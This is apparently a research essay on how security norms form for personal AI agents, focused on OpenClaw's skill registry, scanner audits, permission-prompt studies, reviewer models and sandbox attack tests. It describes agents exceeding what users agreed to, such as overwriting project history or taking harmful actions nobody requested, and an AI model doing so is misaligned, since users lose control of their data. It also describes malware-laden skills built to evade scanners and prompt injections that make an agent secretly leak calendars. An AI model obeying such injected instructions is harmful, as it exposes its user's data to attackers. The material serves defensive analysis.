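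Zittrain's theory fits plugins and Android best. His account of why warning boxes fail describes what went wrong with ActiveX very well, and the gatekeeper he imagined in 2006 closely resembles Google's developer verification twenty years later. The iPhone fits less well than its reputation suggests, because Apple sold it locked before anyone had abused it, then partly opened it after hobbyists had shown that people wanted outside apps. *Dr. Generative* (2010), a mostly admiring review of Zittrain's later book, also uses the iPhone to show both strengths and weaknesses in his argument. People left Kazaa largely because of lawsuits and convenient legal music, and there is little sign that they left out of fear for their private files.

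Of the five cases, connected devices fit Zittrain's theory least well. A camera that runs only its maker's software is an information appliance by his definition, yet criminals hijacked such devices in huge numbers. A locked device is safe only if somebody maintains it, and the makers had little reason to do so.

A fair test of Wu's theory needs a definition of "open" fixed in advance. Here, an industry is open if a newcomer can reach most users without any one company's permission. By this definition, browser add-ons and iPhone apps moved from open to closed, if the hobbyists' brief period counts as open, and Android is moving the same way. Email has moved only partway, because anyone can still run a mail server, though large providers may not deliver its messages. No corporation or cartel took over connected devices. File sharing started with Napster's central index and became less centralised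 before licensed services displaced it. The end of Flash partly reversed the pattern, since a public web standard replaced one company's product. Wu's Cycle describes two cases reasonably well but does not predict their timing.

Von Hippel's theory fits the proposals in three of the cases. Volunteers blocked Flash before browser makers did, hobbyists built an iPhone app catalogue before Apple, and people who ran mail servers started the blocklists and SPF. He counts a company as a user when it benefits from using something, so PayPal's part in designing DMARC also fits if its aim was to stop criminals from forging its mail. But producers do not always welcome what users make. When hobbyists made a version of Kazaa without the advertising programs, its owner responded with copyright complaints. The theory also fails for connected devices, where the proposals came from experts and officials.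 Most owners of hijacked cameras never noticed a problem, so they had no reason to invent a solution.

A combined theory explains the outcomes better than any of the four alone. People affected by a problem propose a norm, and it becomes binding when someone who can turn away violators also bears enough of the loss, or can act easily enough, to enforce it. If nobody is in that position, the problem lasts until a government steps in or the technology declines. This theory fits all six rows, but it was derived from them, so we can't use them to test it.

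### Lasting norms from open communities

People remember these five cases largely because an established company, a court or a government ended up in charge, so they are a poor guide to how often open communities succeed. Signed Linux packages, OpenSSH and free web encryption are useful additions because open communities did much more of the work in those cases.

Debian, a version of Linux that volunteers maintain, distributes tens of thousands of programs from its own archive. The archive publishes a signed file with the fingerprints of its package lists, and those lists contain a fingerprint for every package. A user's computer, which already holds Debian's public key, checks the signature, then the lists, then the package, so a stranger who hosts a copy of the archive can't slip in an altered program. Volunteers proposed this norm, made it a default in 2007 and controlled the archive.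 Users can add other sources, so the norm only mildly excludes outside software.

Signatures have the same limit here as they did for ActiveX. In 2024, someone who had earned the trust of xz, a small compression software project, hid a back door in its software, and Debian's development versions distributed it with valid signatures. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins had become slightly slow and found the back door before it reached Debian's stable version.

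OpenSSH replaced telnet, a program for controlling a distant computer that sent everything, including passwords, as readable text. Tatu Ylönen, a researcher in Helsinki, wrote the original SSH in 1995 after an attacker captured passwords on his university's network. He started a company, and later versions had more restrictive licences. In 1999 the developers of OpenBSD, a volunteer-run operating system, built OpenSSH from an older free version. Linux distributions, Apple and eventually Microsoft all included it. SSH had begun to close, as Wu would expect, but the open version prevailed and has stayed open for more than 25 years.

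Administrators switched to SSH without being forced to. Anderson and Moore explain that SSH gave a firm real benefits even if no other firm used it, so it could spread one firm at a time. In the terms of the worked example, most of the loss from a stolen password fell on the organisation that could install the fix.

Let's Encrypt lowered the cost of the fix instead. It gave certificates away and automated the work, which did for many website owners what cutting the cost from 10 to below 6 would do for the user in the example. They could now gain from acting even with no liability. Hosting companies and Chrome's warnings also contributed, and Let's Encrypt had corporate sponsors, so the success was shared. It's hard to say how far free certificates would have spread without the warnings.

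These cases weaken the idea that a norm needs a powerful company behind it. Volunteers can own a control point, as they do at Debian, and a norm may not need a control point if it mainly protects the people who adopt it. For personal agents, isolation that protects the user's own files is more like SSH, so an open project could plausibly spread it. Limits on what an agent may send to strangers are more like DMARC, because much of the benefit goes to other people.

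### What eight hand-picked cases can support

A large company that owned a platform or mail service could exclude violators in three of the five original cases (plugins, apps and email). If the five were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 15% to 95%. Adding the three new cases makes it four out of eight, counting Chrome's warnings as exclusion, and the interval runs from about 16% to 84%. These ranges understate the uncertainty because the cases weren't chosen at random and aren't independent. Google was involved in plugins, Android, email and web encryption, so some of the apparent pattern may be specific to Google.

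Starr complained that Wu saw a pattern in the present and then found it everywhere in the past. That complaint applies to any small set of chosen histories. A fairer test would start with cases chosen without regard to outcome, such as every internet technology that reached a million users before 2010. People who didn't know the theories would then fill in the table.

Eight cases can still disprove sweeping claims. OpenSSH and Debian show that open communities can set lasting security norms, and connected devices show that platform vendors don't always step in. The cases can also support a claim about a mechanism if the order of events is clear. For example, administrators closed their relays after mail bounced. But eight cases aren't enough to estimate the odds that Apple, an open project or a legislature will set a particular norm for personal agents. Those estimates have to rest mainly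 on evidence about the agents themselves.

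## Measurements of the open agent ecosystem

OpenClaw is a good test of whether a grassroots project can produce safety norms for personal agents. It spread months before Meta or OpenAI released a comparable product, and outsiders can inspect its code, its security advisories and much of its skill registry, ClawHub. Although OpenClaw's maintainers can't stop anyone from copying its code, they can control which skills ClawHub offers, much as Debian's volunteers decide what goes into their archive.

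### The malicious skills of February 2026

At the start of February 2026, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub. The security company Snyk (2026) pointed out that nobody reviewed skills before publication and that each one ran with all the permissions of the agent that loaded it. Authors were submitting more than 500 skills a day, up from fewer than 50 in mid-January.

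A typical malicious skill offered something popular, such as tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising videos. Its instructions listed a "prerequisite" program to download from another site, and that program was malware that stole passwords and other credentials. Attackers often put the malware in a password-protected archive so that automated scanners could not inspect it. The skill itself could be little more than a page of text with a link, so a virus scanner had almost nothing to detect.

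Koi (2026), another security company, checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341, or 12%, were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By February 16 Koi had counted 824 malicious skills, but the registry had grown to more than 10,700, so the malicious share had fallen below 8%.

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a study that classifies agent designs, describes a period in early 2026 when the OpenClaw project had no steering committee, security response team or code review for skills.

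OpenClaw responded the same month by sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service owned by Google. According to OpenClaw's announcement, VirusTotal first compares the skill's files with those it has on record. If it has no analysis of them, a language model checks what the instructions and any scripts would do. ClawHub automatically approves a skill that gets a "benign" verdict. A "suspicious" skill stays available with a warning, and nobody can download a "malicious" one. VirusTotal repeats the scan daily in case a skill changes.

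Within ClawHub, OpenClaw proposed a norm, made it the default and excluded skills that broke it. It conceded that scanning was "not a silver bullet", since plain-language instructions in a skill can direct an agent to do harm without matching any virus signature. It also appointed Jamieson O'Reilly, who had found the exposed control pages, as lead security adviser, and promised to publish a threat model, which its documentation included by October.

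### A registry that doubled in three months

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) measured what remained after the boom, using copies of the registry they made on March 20, June 22 and July 14, 2026. Their June work overwrote most of the March copy, so they reconstructed the March total from surviving records and the creation dates of skills still listed in June.

ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in the 91 days between the first two snapshots, a net gain of about 350 a day. Authors had created 63% of the skills listed in June during March and April. By mid-July the total was 68,096, and the net gain had slowed to about 130 a day.

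There was little visible sign that users were checking the skills. In June, 77.86% of skills had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had a comment. A star shows only that somebody clicked on it. The registry recorded an owner for 99.82% of skills, but knowing who published software doesn't make it safe, as Authenticode showed in the 1990s.

Xiong and Zhang also searched the text of the 64,324 skills they could read for signs of twelve kinds of privileged action, such as running commands, using the network, handling credentials or deleting things. They found signs of at least one in 85.06% of these skills. Signs of running commands appeared in 58%, of network access in 57%, and of destructive actions in under 2%.

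The 85% figure measures how many skills involve some kind of privileged action, and is only weak evidence of how many would abuse it. The search relied almost entirely on text patterns and counted any web address as network access. An honest skill for moving a meeting would match because it has to contact a calendar. Skills without stars or comments were no more likely to match than the rest. Skills with at least one comment showed signs of slightly more kinds of privileged action, perhaps because people comment on skills that do more.

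Xiong and Zhang's study gives a registry little reason to use popularity as a substitute for review. They tested whether seven simple features, including downloads, stars and the number of versions, were associated with a skill still being listed in July. No association was consistent across periods and groups of skills. Among skills created before the March snapshot, those with more downloads were less likely to remain listed. This is only indirect evidence about safety. Over 97% of the June skills were still listed in July, and a skill can disappear either because its author withdrew it or because a moderator removed it.

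Reviewers could use download counts to decide where to start. The most popular tenth of skills accounted for 46.93% of all downloads, so reviewing about 6,500 skills would cover nearly half of what users install. A small team could plausibly do that, but it would have to review skills again after updates, and 41% of skills had more than one version.

### Three scanners and two human reviewers

By June, ClawHub displayed results from three scanners: a static analyser, which examines files without running them, a scanner built on a language model, and VirusTotal. All three gave a definite result for 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these (39%), but all three flagged only 446.

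The language-model scanner rated 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious, while VirusTotal rated 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious. Under the February rules, suspicious skills stay up with a warning, so most flags led only to a warning for users.

To find out which scanner was right, Xiong and Zhang needed a standard to compare them with. They wanted to be certain that the reviewers and the scanners had judged exactly the same files, but ClawHub's public archive of skill files had gone offline after March, for reasons they don't give. They could therefore use only the 276 skills whose latest version still matched their March copy file for file.

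The sample contained 180 skills from this pool, 80 that at least one scanner had flagged and 100 that none had. Two people with seven and five years of experience labelled all 180 separately, without seeing the scanner results. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person ought to look into, for example about privacy or money. Access to something sensitive was not enough by itself. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed to flag 69 skills. The results below weight each sampled skill by the number of similar skills in the pool, so they are estimates for all 276.

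| Scanner | Share of the reviewers' flags it caught (sensitivity) | Share of its own flags the reviewers agreed with (precision) | Share of the pool it would flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% | 35% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% | 19% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 74.84% | 11% |

The last column is calculated from the published rates, which imply that the reviewers would have flagged about 107 of the 276 skills, or 39%. The language-model scanner catches 61.06% of those, or about 65 skills. It also wrongly flags 18.72% of the other 169, or about 32 skills, for a total of 97. Depending on which of the three scanners an analyst relied on, they could report that 11%, 19% or 35% of the same 276 skills were a problem.

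Combining the scanners helps little. Reviewers still had concerns about roughly 37 of the skills that no scanner flagged, or about 24% of them. Treating any flag as a warning would therefore have caught about 70 of the 107 skills that concerned reviewers, only about five more than the language-model scanner catches alone.

The audit has serious limits. Its pool contains fewer than one in 200 of the skills that all three scanners covered, and only ones that nobody had updated since March. VirusTotal flagged about 8% of skills across the registry but would flag 19% of this pool, so the pool is clearly not typical. A stricter pair of reviewers would also have changed every rate in the table. I trust the exact percentages less than the general finding that the scanners miss a lot.

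### Why published shares range from under 1% to 39%

Other counts of bad skills vary for similar reasons. Snyk found security flaws of any kind, including passwords that authors had left in the text by mistake, in 36.82% of 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second catalogue. Its headline described this figure as the share with prompt injection, but Snyk's table shows prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 skills, identified 49 as likely malicious. Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks carried malicious payloads, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

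| Source | Skills checked | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | Malicious | 12% |
| Koi, February 16 | Over 10,700 | Malicious | Under 8% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Any security flaw | 36.8% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | At least one critical flaw | 13.4% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Malicious, confirmed by a person | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | Likely malicious | 1.9% |
| Xiong and Zhang | 61,990 | At least one scanner flagged it | 39% |
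| Xiong and Zhang | 61,990 | All three scanners flagged it | 0.7% |

The two figures of 1.9% agree partly by chance. Snyk reviewed only hundreds of skills by hand, so its 76 confirmed cases are a minimum. Koi's 12% comes almost entirely from one attacker's ClawHavoc campaign, without which Koi would have counted six skills, or 0.2%. Republishing the same malware under a hundred names can raise the share without endangering many more people. Koi and Snyk also used their findings to promote their scanning tools, which doesn't make the counts wrong but may help explain Snyk's headline.

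### A security model for one trusted person

OpenClaw has been much more reluctant to restrict the agent itself. Its published security model assumes that each agent serves one trusted operator. By default, the agent can run commands on the host computer without asking, which the project describes as "intentional UX" (user experience), not a vulnerability. Maintainers usually close reports of successful prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a login, a sandbox or another documented barrier.

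Under this policy, if a hostile email gets the agent to forward the user's calendar to a stranger, that does not count as a bug in OpenClaw. The policy is a sensible way to sort bug reports, but it leaves users to manage a risk that most are poorly equipped to handle.

The maintainers have reasons for not turning on a sandbox by default, since it would block some of what people install OpenClaw to do. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher, told Fortune (2026) that more access makes such an agent both more interesting and more dangerous. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, writes in a post on its site that some security fixes have already taken features away from ordinary users, mostly to stop attacks that someone running an agent alone at home would never face.

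In the same post he criticises *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He objects that the researchers disabled guardrails, gave the agents broad shell access (the power to run commands) and left sandboxing off, then presented the results as what users get out of the box. According to OpenClaw's own documentation, agents do run commands unsandboxed and without approval prompts by default, though he is right that giving an agent administrator powers is not normal.

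By October, OpenClaw's *Security* page described the defaults as conservative. Its examples concern who can reach the agent. The control program normally accepts connections only from the same computer, and on most chat services a stranger who writes to the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer. These protections address the exposed control pages that O'Reilly had found, but not the hostile email, which arrives in a mailbox the agent already reads.

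The developers of Hermes, a rival open agent, state in their security policy that only the operating system can contain a hostile language model. OpenClaw's developers say their agent can also enforce rules in its own code, for instance by denying a tool or moving risky work into a sandbox, but users have to configure much of this themselves. If Hermes's developers are right, even open projects depend on Apple, Microsoft and the maintainers of Linux for their most important protection.

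### The maintainers' account of progress

Steinberger argues that OpenClaw became safer faster because it was open. Between January 10 and April 30, 2026, OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports. It published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 marked critical, it rejected 95. Some of the rejected reports described only the agent's intended ability to run commands.

The high rejection rate partly reflects the project's definition of a vulnerability, which excludes reports about prompt injection alone. The trend in published advisories is more informative. OpenClaw had published 647 by late August, about 112 of them in the four months after April and 535 in the previous four months. This fits Steinberger's claim that new reports have fallen sharply as the code improved. It also fits a simpler explanation, that fewer people were looking for vulnerabilities once the excitement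 had passed.

He also reports that the team closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in a single month, about 460 of which were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. That many false alarms is believable, given that human reviewers disagreed with about half of VirusTotal's flags. Volunteers therefore spent much of their time correcting false alarms, while dangerous skills probably went unflagged.

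OpenClaw's code remains public, but its registry has become harder for outsiders to check. The skill archive that Xiong and Zhang relied on was still offline in July, and ClawHub had stopped showing the text of comments.

The project's organisation has improved more clearly. A nonprofit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now looks after it, with a full-time team and signed releases. The foundation sells nothing and relies on donations. More than thirty organisations are donors or partners, including Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Tencent. OpenClaw argues that this funding frees it from investors who want a return, and that its only obligation is to stay useful enough for people to keep donating. That obligation gives it good reason to fix embarrassing flaws, but less reason to switch on protections that make the agent less useful.

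In April, Ruan (2026) judged in *Governance by Design* that the OpenClaw ecosystem had plenty of technical infrastructure but "almost no active governance". However, he used his own checklist, which few software projects would pass.

### Version 2.0

OpenClaw released version 2.0 on August 30, 2026. TechSpot (2026) reports that the release included more than 16,000 merged contributions from 933 people, about half of all merged contributions in the project's history. The team had set out to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app, and ended up reworking much of the code. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) also lists changes to memory, skills, plugins and security.

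The release left sandboxing and approval prompts off by default, although OpenClaw has a command that warns users about risky settings. People who choose the hardened setup probably already understand the danger, and simpler installation brings in people who don't.

Version 2.0 also made it easier for several people to share an agent. By September, OpenClaw had widened its trust model from a single operator to a team whose members trust each other. Its team roles help members collaborate but do not protect them from a hostile colleague, so people who don't trust each other still need separate installations.

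### Stricter relatives and company versions

Anyone who dislikes these defaults can build a different agent, and many people have. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) listed 30 similar projects in March. NanoClaw runs its assistant in a container, a sealed-off environment on the user's computer. ZeptoClaw emphasises isolation and scans for exposed passwords. ZeroClaw appears in the list mainly for its low overhead. Only seven of the 30 descriptions mention isolation, security or safety, while about half call the program small or lightweight.

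Li, Shu and colleagues report more encouraging results. They classified more than 50 OpenClaw derivatives and found that most of the innovation concerned security, how the agent executes tasks and where it runs. These categories are broad, however. A version for old phones would count as a change in where the agent runs, even if it were no safer. A stricter derivative also protects only the people who choose it. NanoClaw shows that an open project can make isolation the default, but it cannot impose that default on OpenClaw's users.

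Large companies have adapted OpenClaw too. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs it inside OpenShell, a sandbox enforced by the operating system's kernel. OpenClaw recommends OpenShell as one option for a hardened setup, so people can use NVIDIA's sandbox without installing NemoClaw. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was internally testing an OpenClaw-based desktop called ClawPilot. Tencent assigned full-time maintainers to security and ClawHub, even though China had restricted OpenClaw in state agencies and banks in March.

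Steinberger joined OpenAI, a move Willison (2026) recorded in mid-February along with the plan to hand OpenClaw to an independent foundation. He now runs a team there called Claw Labs, which works on what he calls shared product improvements. OpenAI also gives the project free use of its models and a tool that searches for security flaws. A plugin lets OpenClaw users run Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside OpenClaw with Codex's checks on individual actions.

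The relationship between companies and an open project could be influence, where companies adopt what the project worked out, or absorption, where they gradually take over its decisions. There is good evidence that OpenClaw influenced companies' products. It showed that people wanted an agent with access to their messages and accounts, and companies then built on its code or released their own agents, much as von Hippel would predict. On safety, the relationship looks more like absorption, because companies have contributed a large share of the labour and some of the strongest tools.

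So far the companies and OpenClaw have exchanged people and code much more than safety norms, and the companies don't seem to control OpenClaw's defaults. Meta's Muse asks before it sends an email, and NVIDIA sandboxes the whole agent. OpenClaw still does neither by default, even after months of support from NVIDIA and OpenAI. If these backers were dictating its safety policy, they would probably have started with these two protections.

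OpenClaw's first year is some evidence against the idea, suggested by the comparison with SSH, that isolation could spread through an open project because it protects the person who adopts it. SSH did everything telnet did and also hid the password, so administrators lost almost nothing by switching. A sandbox removes some of the access that made people want the agent, and OpenClaw's maintainers have so far let users decide whether to give up that access.

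## Experiments on permission prompts and isolation

The better approval prompts and sandboxing work, the more serious a mistake it is for OpenClaw to leave them off. Researchers and companies have now tested both.

### What Android users noticed

The best early evidence comes from the permission lists Android used to show when users installed an app. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 find and install an app on their own phones. Each survey respondent saw three of eleven permission warnings, chosen at random, and had to pick out what each permission let an app do.

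In both studies, only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions during an installation. In the laboratory study, 42% of participants did not know that permissions existed. In the survey, 3% of respondents answered all three questions correctly.

A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe cancelling an installation because of its permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that this careful minority might protect other users by writing reviews. That idea applies poorly to personal agents because an agent's request to send a particular email appears once, to one person, while an app's permission list was the same for everyone.

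### How often people approve an agent's requests

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for Claude Code, its agent for programmers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission requests, while *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests.

A 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 requests in 100 if the other three were harmful. To test whether people reject the harmful ones, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one ordinary request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it.

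The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more often it turns out not to matter. Ordinary Claude Code users reject 3% of all requests, and most requests are harmless. These users are different people from the testers, but the similar rates suggest that after 50 requests, a request's content hardly affected whether testers approved it.

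Habituation can be a sensible response to a badly designed prompt. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each request properly takes ten seconds. A careful user would spend nearly three hours reading for every dangerous request.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been hastier than the rest, so habituation might not account for the whole drop. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts. Still, if the prompts protect users well, the bias would have to be very large to produce a figure as low as 13.6%.

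Programmers' own accounts of how they handle permission requests are somewhat more favorable. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

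In the survey, 98.1% of respondents were more comfortable granting read-only access. That preference makes sense for a programmer worried about damaged files, but an agent with read-only access can still leak data if it has a way to send it. More than half also said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, so they are not typical users of a personal agent.

### People without a software background

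In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested people who are more like Muse's customers. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through a day of mail, calendar and travel tasks. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for those tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond them.

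One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged for review, which included all seven that went too far. The third group first set separate rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Group | Requests each person saw, on average | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about everything | 18.0 | 59.6% |
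| Asked about what a model picked out | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set their own rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules did so badly because people mostly put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an excess action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. In this group, 74% of those who got a request to read private messages approved it, compared with 35% of the group that saw everything. The two groups aren't fully comparable, because anyone who had chosen "never" for private information did not get the request. Some participants also joined the third group without random assignment.

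Although Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as excessive, not all the approvals were mistakes. Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which seems harmless. But participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so a company could not use customer satisfaction to determine which design protects people.

People who saw 10 requests were no more careful than people who saw 18. A session of about 11 minutes may be too short for habituation, or cutting the number of prompts may not help much unless the remaining ones make it obvious what is wrong. Making it obvious is hard when the harmful step looks like part of the job. In *Invisible Ink Threats* (2026), a simulated novice approved roughly three-quarters or more of the malicious steps, and three real people did much the same.

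### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's riskier actions before they happen. In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that auto mode had let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, but would have interrupted everybody.

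The reviewer did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and an early version of the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. That version blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. An initial, more suspicious filter missed 6.6% of the mistakes but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, which most users would find intolerable.

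In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. Someone who asks the agent to tidy up code hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, if a user tells a personal agent to handle requests to move meetings, it is unclear whether that covers telling a client where the user will be all week.

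Auto mode's reviewer receives the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes, but not the emails or web pages the agent has read. Instructions in a hostile email therefore can't reach the reviewer directly. But the reviewer also can't check whether a detail, such as a date, came from a colleague's message.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without a reviewer, so the low success rate was mostly due to the models themselves. The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex made a clearer difference, cutting the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that reviewer.

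### Sixteen attacks on four confined agents

Confinement doesn't depend on anyone's judgement at the moment of the attack. Pirch and colleagues installed each of their four agents in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they could reset to a clean state before every attempt. They tried up to 16 attacks, which included reading stored passwords, changing the agent's code and contacting strangers. A monitor in the operating system recorded whether each attack reached its goal, and the researchers counted an attack as a success if it worked within three tries.

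| Agent | Set-up | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Default settings | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside Nvidia's sandbox | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Security-focused rewrite | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Very small agent, sandbox switched on | 7 | 8 | 1 |

OpenClaw and NemoClaw are the most useful pair to compare because both run the same agent. Nvidia's sandbox stopped four of the five attacks on the host computer, along with an attempt to fetch an arbitrary web page. Nanobot, whose core is under 6,000 lines of code, stopped all five attacks on the host once the researchers switched on its sandbox. An attacker could use any of the four agents to message a stranger.

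OpenClaw's score of zero needs qualification. Eleven of the 16 attacks came from a second person who could already chat with the agent, and OpenClaw's security model is not meant to protect users from each other. The choice of model also mattered more than Pirch and colleagues suggest. Their main test used Qwen, an open-weight model. When they ran OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 instead, only five of the 16 attacks worked, but they had not tailored the attacks to that model, and a more persistent attacker would probably have done better.

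Sources disagree about whether OpenClaw now sandboxes commands by default. According to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), versions since the end of March have done so automatically if sandboxing software is already installed. But Pirch and colleagues found no sandboxing in a mid-April version with default settings, and in late August the project's documentation still described it as off. Ordinary users probably shouldn't rely on the default settings to sandbox commands.

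### The cost in useful work

Pirch and colleagues did not measure how much useful work the stricter agents could still do. Four of the attacks did not work on IronClaw because it lacked the features they relied on, which keeps it safe from them but may make it less convenient to use.

In *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), agents under attack completed an average of 93% of their legitimate tasks without extra defences. Policy checks and a sandbox lowered that share slightly and made the agents a little slower. These small effects are encouraging, but they depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Confinement barely hinders an agent whose tasks never leave one folder. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new ability and some tasks need access that breaks the isolation.

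*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) reports on 47 attack scenarios against OpenClaw. Without additional protection, the agent resisted between 17% and 83% of them, depending on the model. Adding an approval layer raised the best result to 91.5%, or 43 of the 47. But no configuration caught as many as a third of the attempts to break out of the sandbox. The paper recommends having the operating system enforce isolation instead of searching for suspicious patterns.

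### Hostile instructions in the meeting example

Suppose a personal agent can open only one working folder and connect only to its user's mail and calendar services, and an email about moving Thursday's meeting contains an injected instruction.

| Injected instruction | Folder limits | Network limits |
|---|---|---|
| Attach the user's tax return to the reply | Stop it, because the agent can't open the file | No effect, because the reply goes through the permitted mail service |
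| Upload the week's calendar to an unfamiliar website | No effect, because the calendar isn't in a folder | Stop it, because the website isn't on the list |
| Email the week's calendar to an outside address | No effect | No effect |
| Delete Friday's other appointments | No effect | No effect |

Network limits and folder limits also support each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a hijacked agent could send out any file it can read if it had no network limits, and could escape the sandbox and reach the network if it had no folder limits.

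The same post claims that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". The last two rows of the table show that this is too strong. Anthropic is more careful in Claude Code's documentation, which warns that any isolation with network access can still leak whatever the agent can read. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes failures along permitted network paths that led Anthropic to revise its designs.

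Keeping passwords and login tokens outside the sandbox prevents an injected instruction from stealing them. For example, a separate program holds the mail password and logs in on the agent's behalf. Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), points out that this works whether the cause is a user, the model or an attacker. But an attacker can still use the running agent to misuse the mailbox.

Stopping the third instruction requires a rule about mail itself. For example, the agent's software could let it write only to people already in the conversation. That would block the outside address, but not an attacker who had sent the original request and was waiting for the reply. A calendar tool that told the agent only whether Friday afternoon is free could help with that case, because the agent would have much less to leak. But the agent then couldn't answer an honest question about where the meeting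 is, and at some point each further restriction prevents it from doing part of its job.

The user may not notice a successful attack. *ZoneClaw* (2026), which tests defences for OpenClaw's memory, includes attacks in which the agent completes the user's task and secretly completes the attacker's as well. For example, a user who asks the agent to move a meeting to Friday would see the meeting moved as requested.

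### Real users, long use and attackers who adapt

Many tests of approval systems leave out the person who has to approve. The evaluation with 47 scenarios had no human operators. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), which proposes a more informative confirmation screen, lists a study with human subjects as future work. People caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so a defence that assumes an attentive user could perform far better in these tests than in a home.

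Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. There seems to be no comparable study of personal agents, and none that follows the same users for months to see whether they keep reading the prompts.

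Attackers also learn from failure, but Trajectory Labs' attacks did not change when they failed. Its 72 scenarios were new to the models under test, but the attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's automated attacker, which did respond to failure, was far more successful than fixed attacks. Even for Trajectory Labs' fixed attacks, 72 scenarios without a success are statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, because repeating a scenario ten times adds little new information.

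Defenders can also improve. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode and shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a second set that Anthropic had not seen. Its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, which still gives attackers reason to keep trying.

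### Who can supply each protection

Folder and network limits need support from the operating system, because a hijacked agent could switch off limits that exist only in its own software. But developers don't necessarily need the operating system vendor's cooperation. Anthropic built its open-source sandbox from features already in Linux and macOS, and Li and colleagues list a small open project, Autobot, that uses kernel sandboxing. Nanobot's developers, however, left their sandbox off by default because it works only on Linux and they wanted the agent to run on Windows and macOS too. An operating system vendor could make sandboxing much easier by providing a standard sandbox for agents, and only the vendor could impose one on agents whose developers don't want it.

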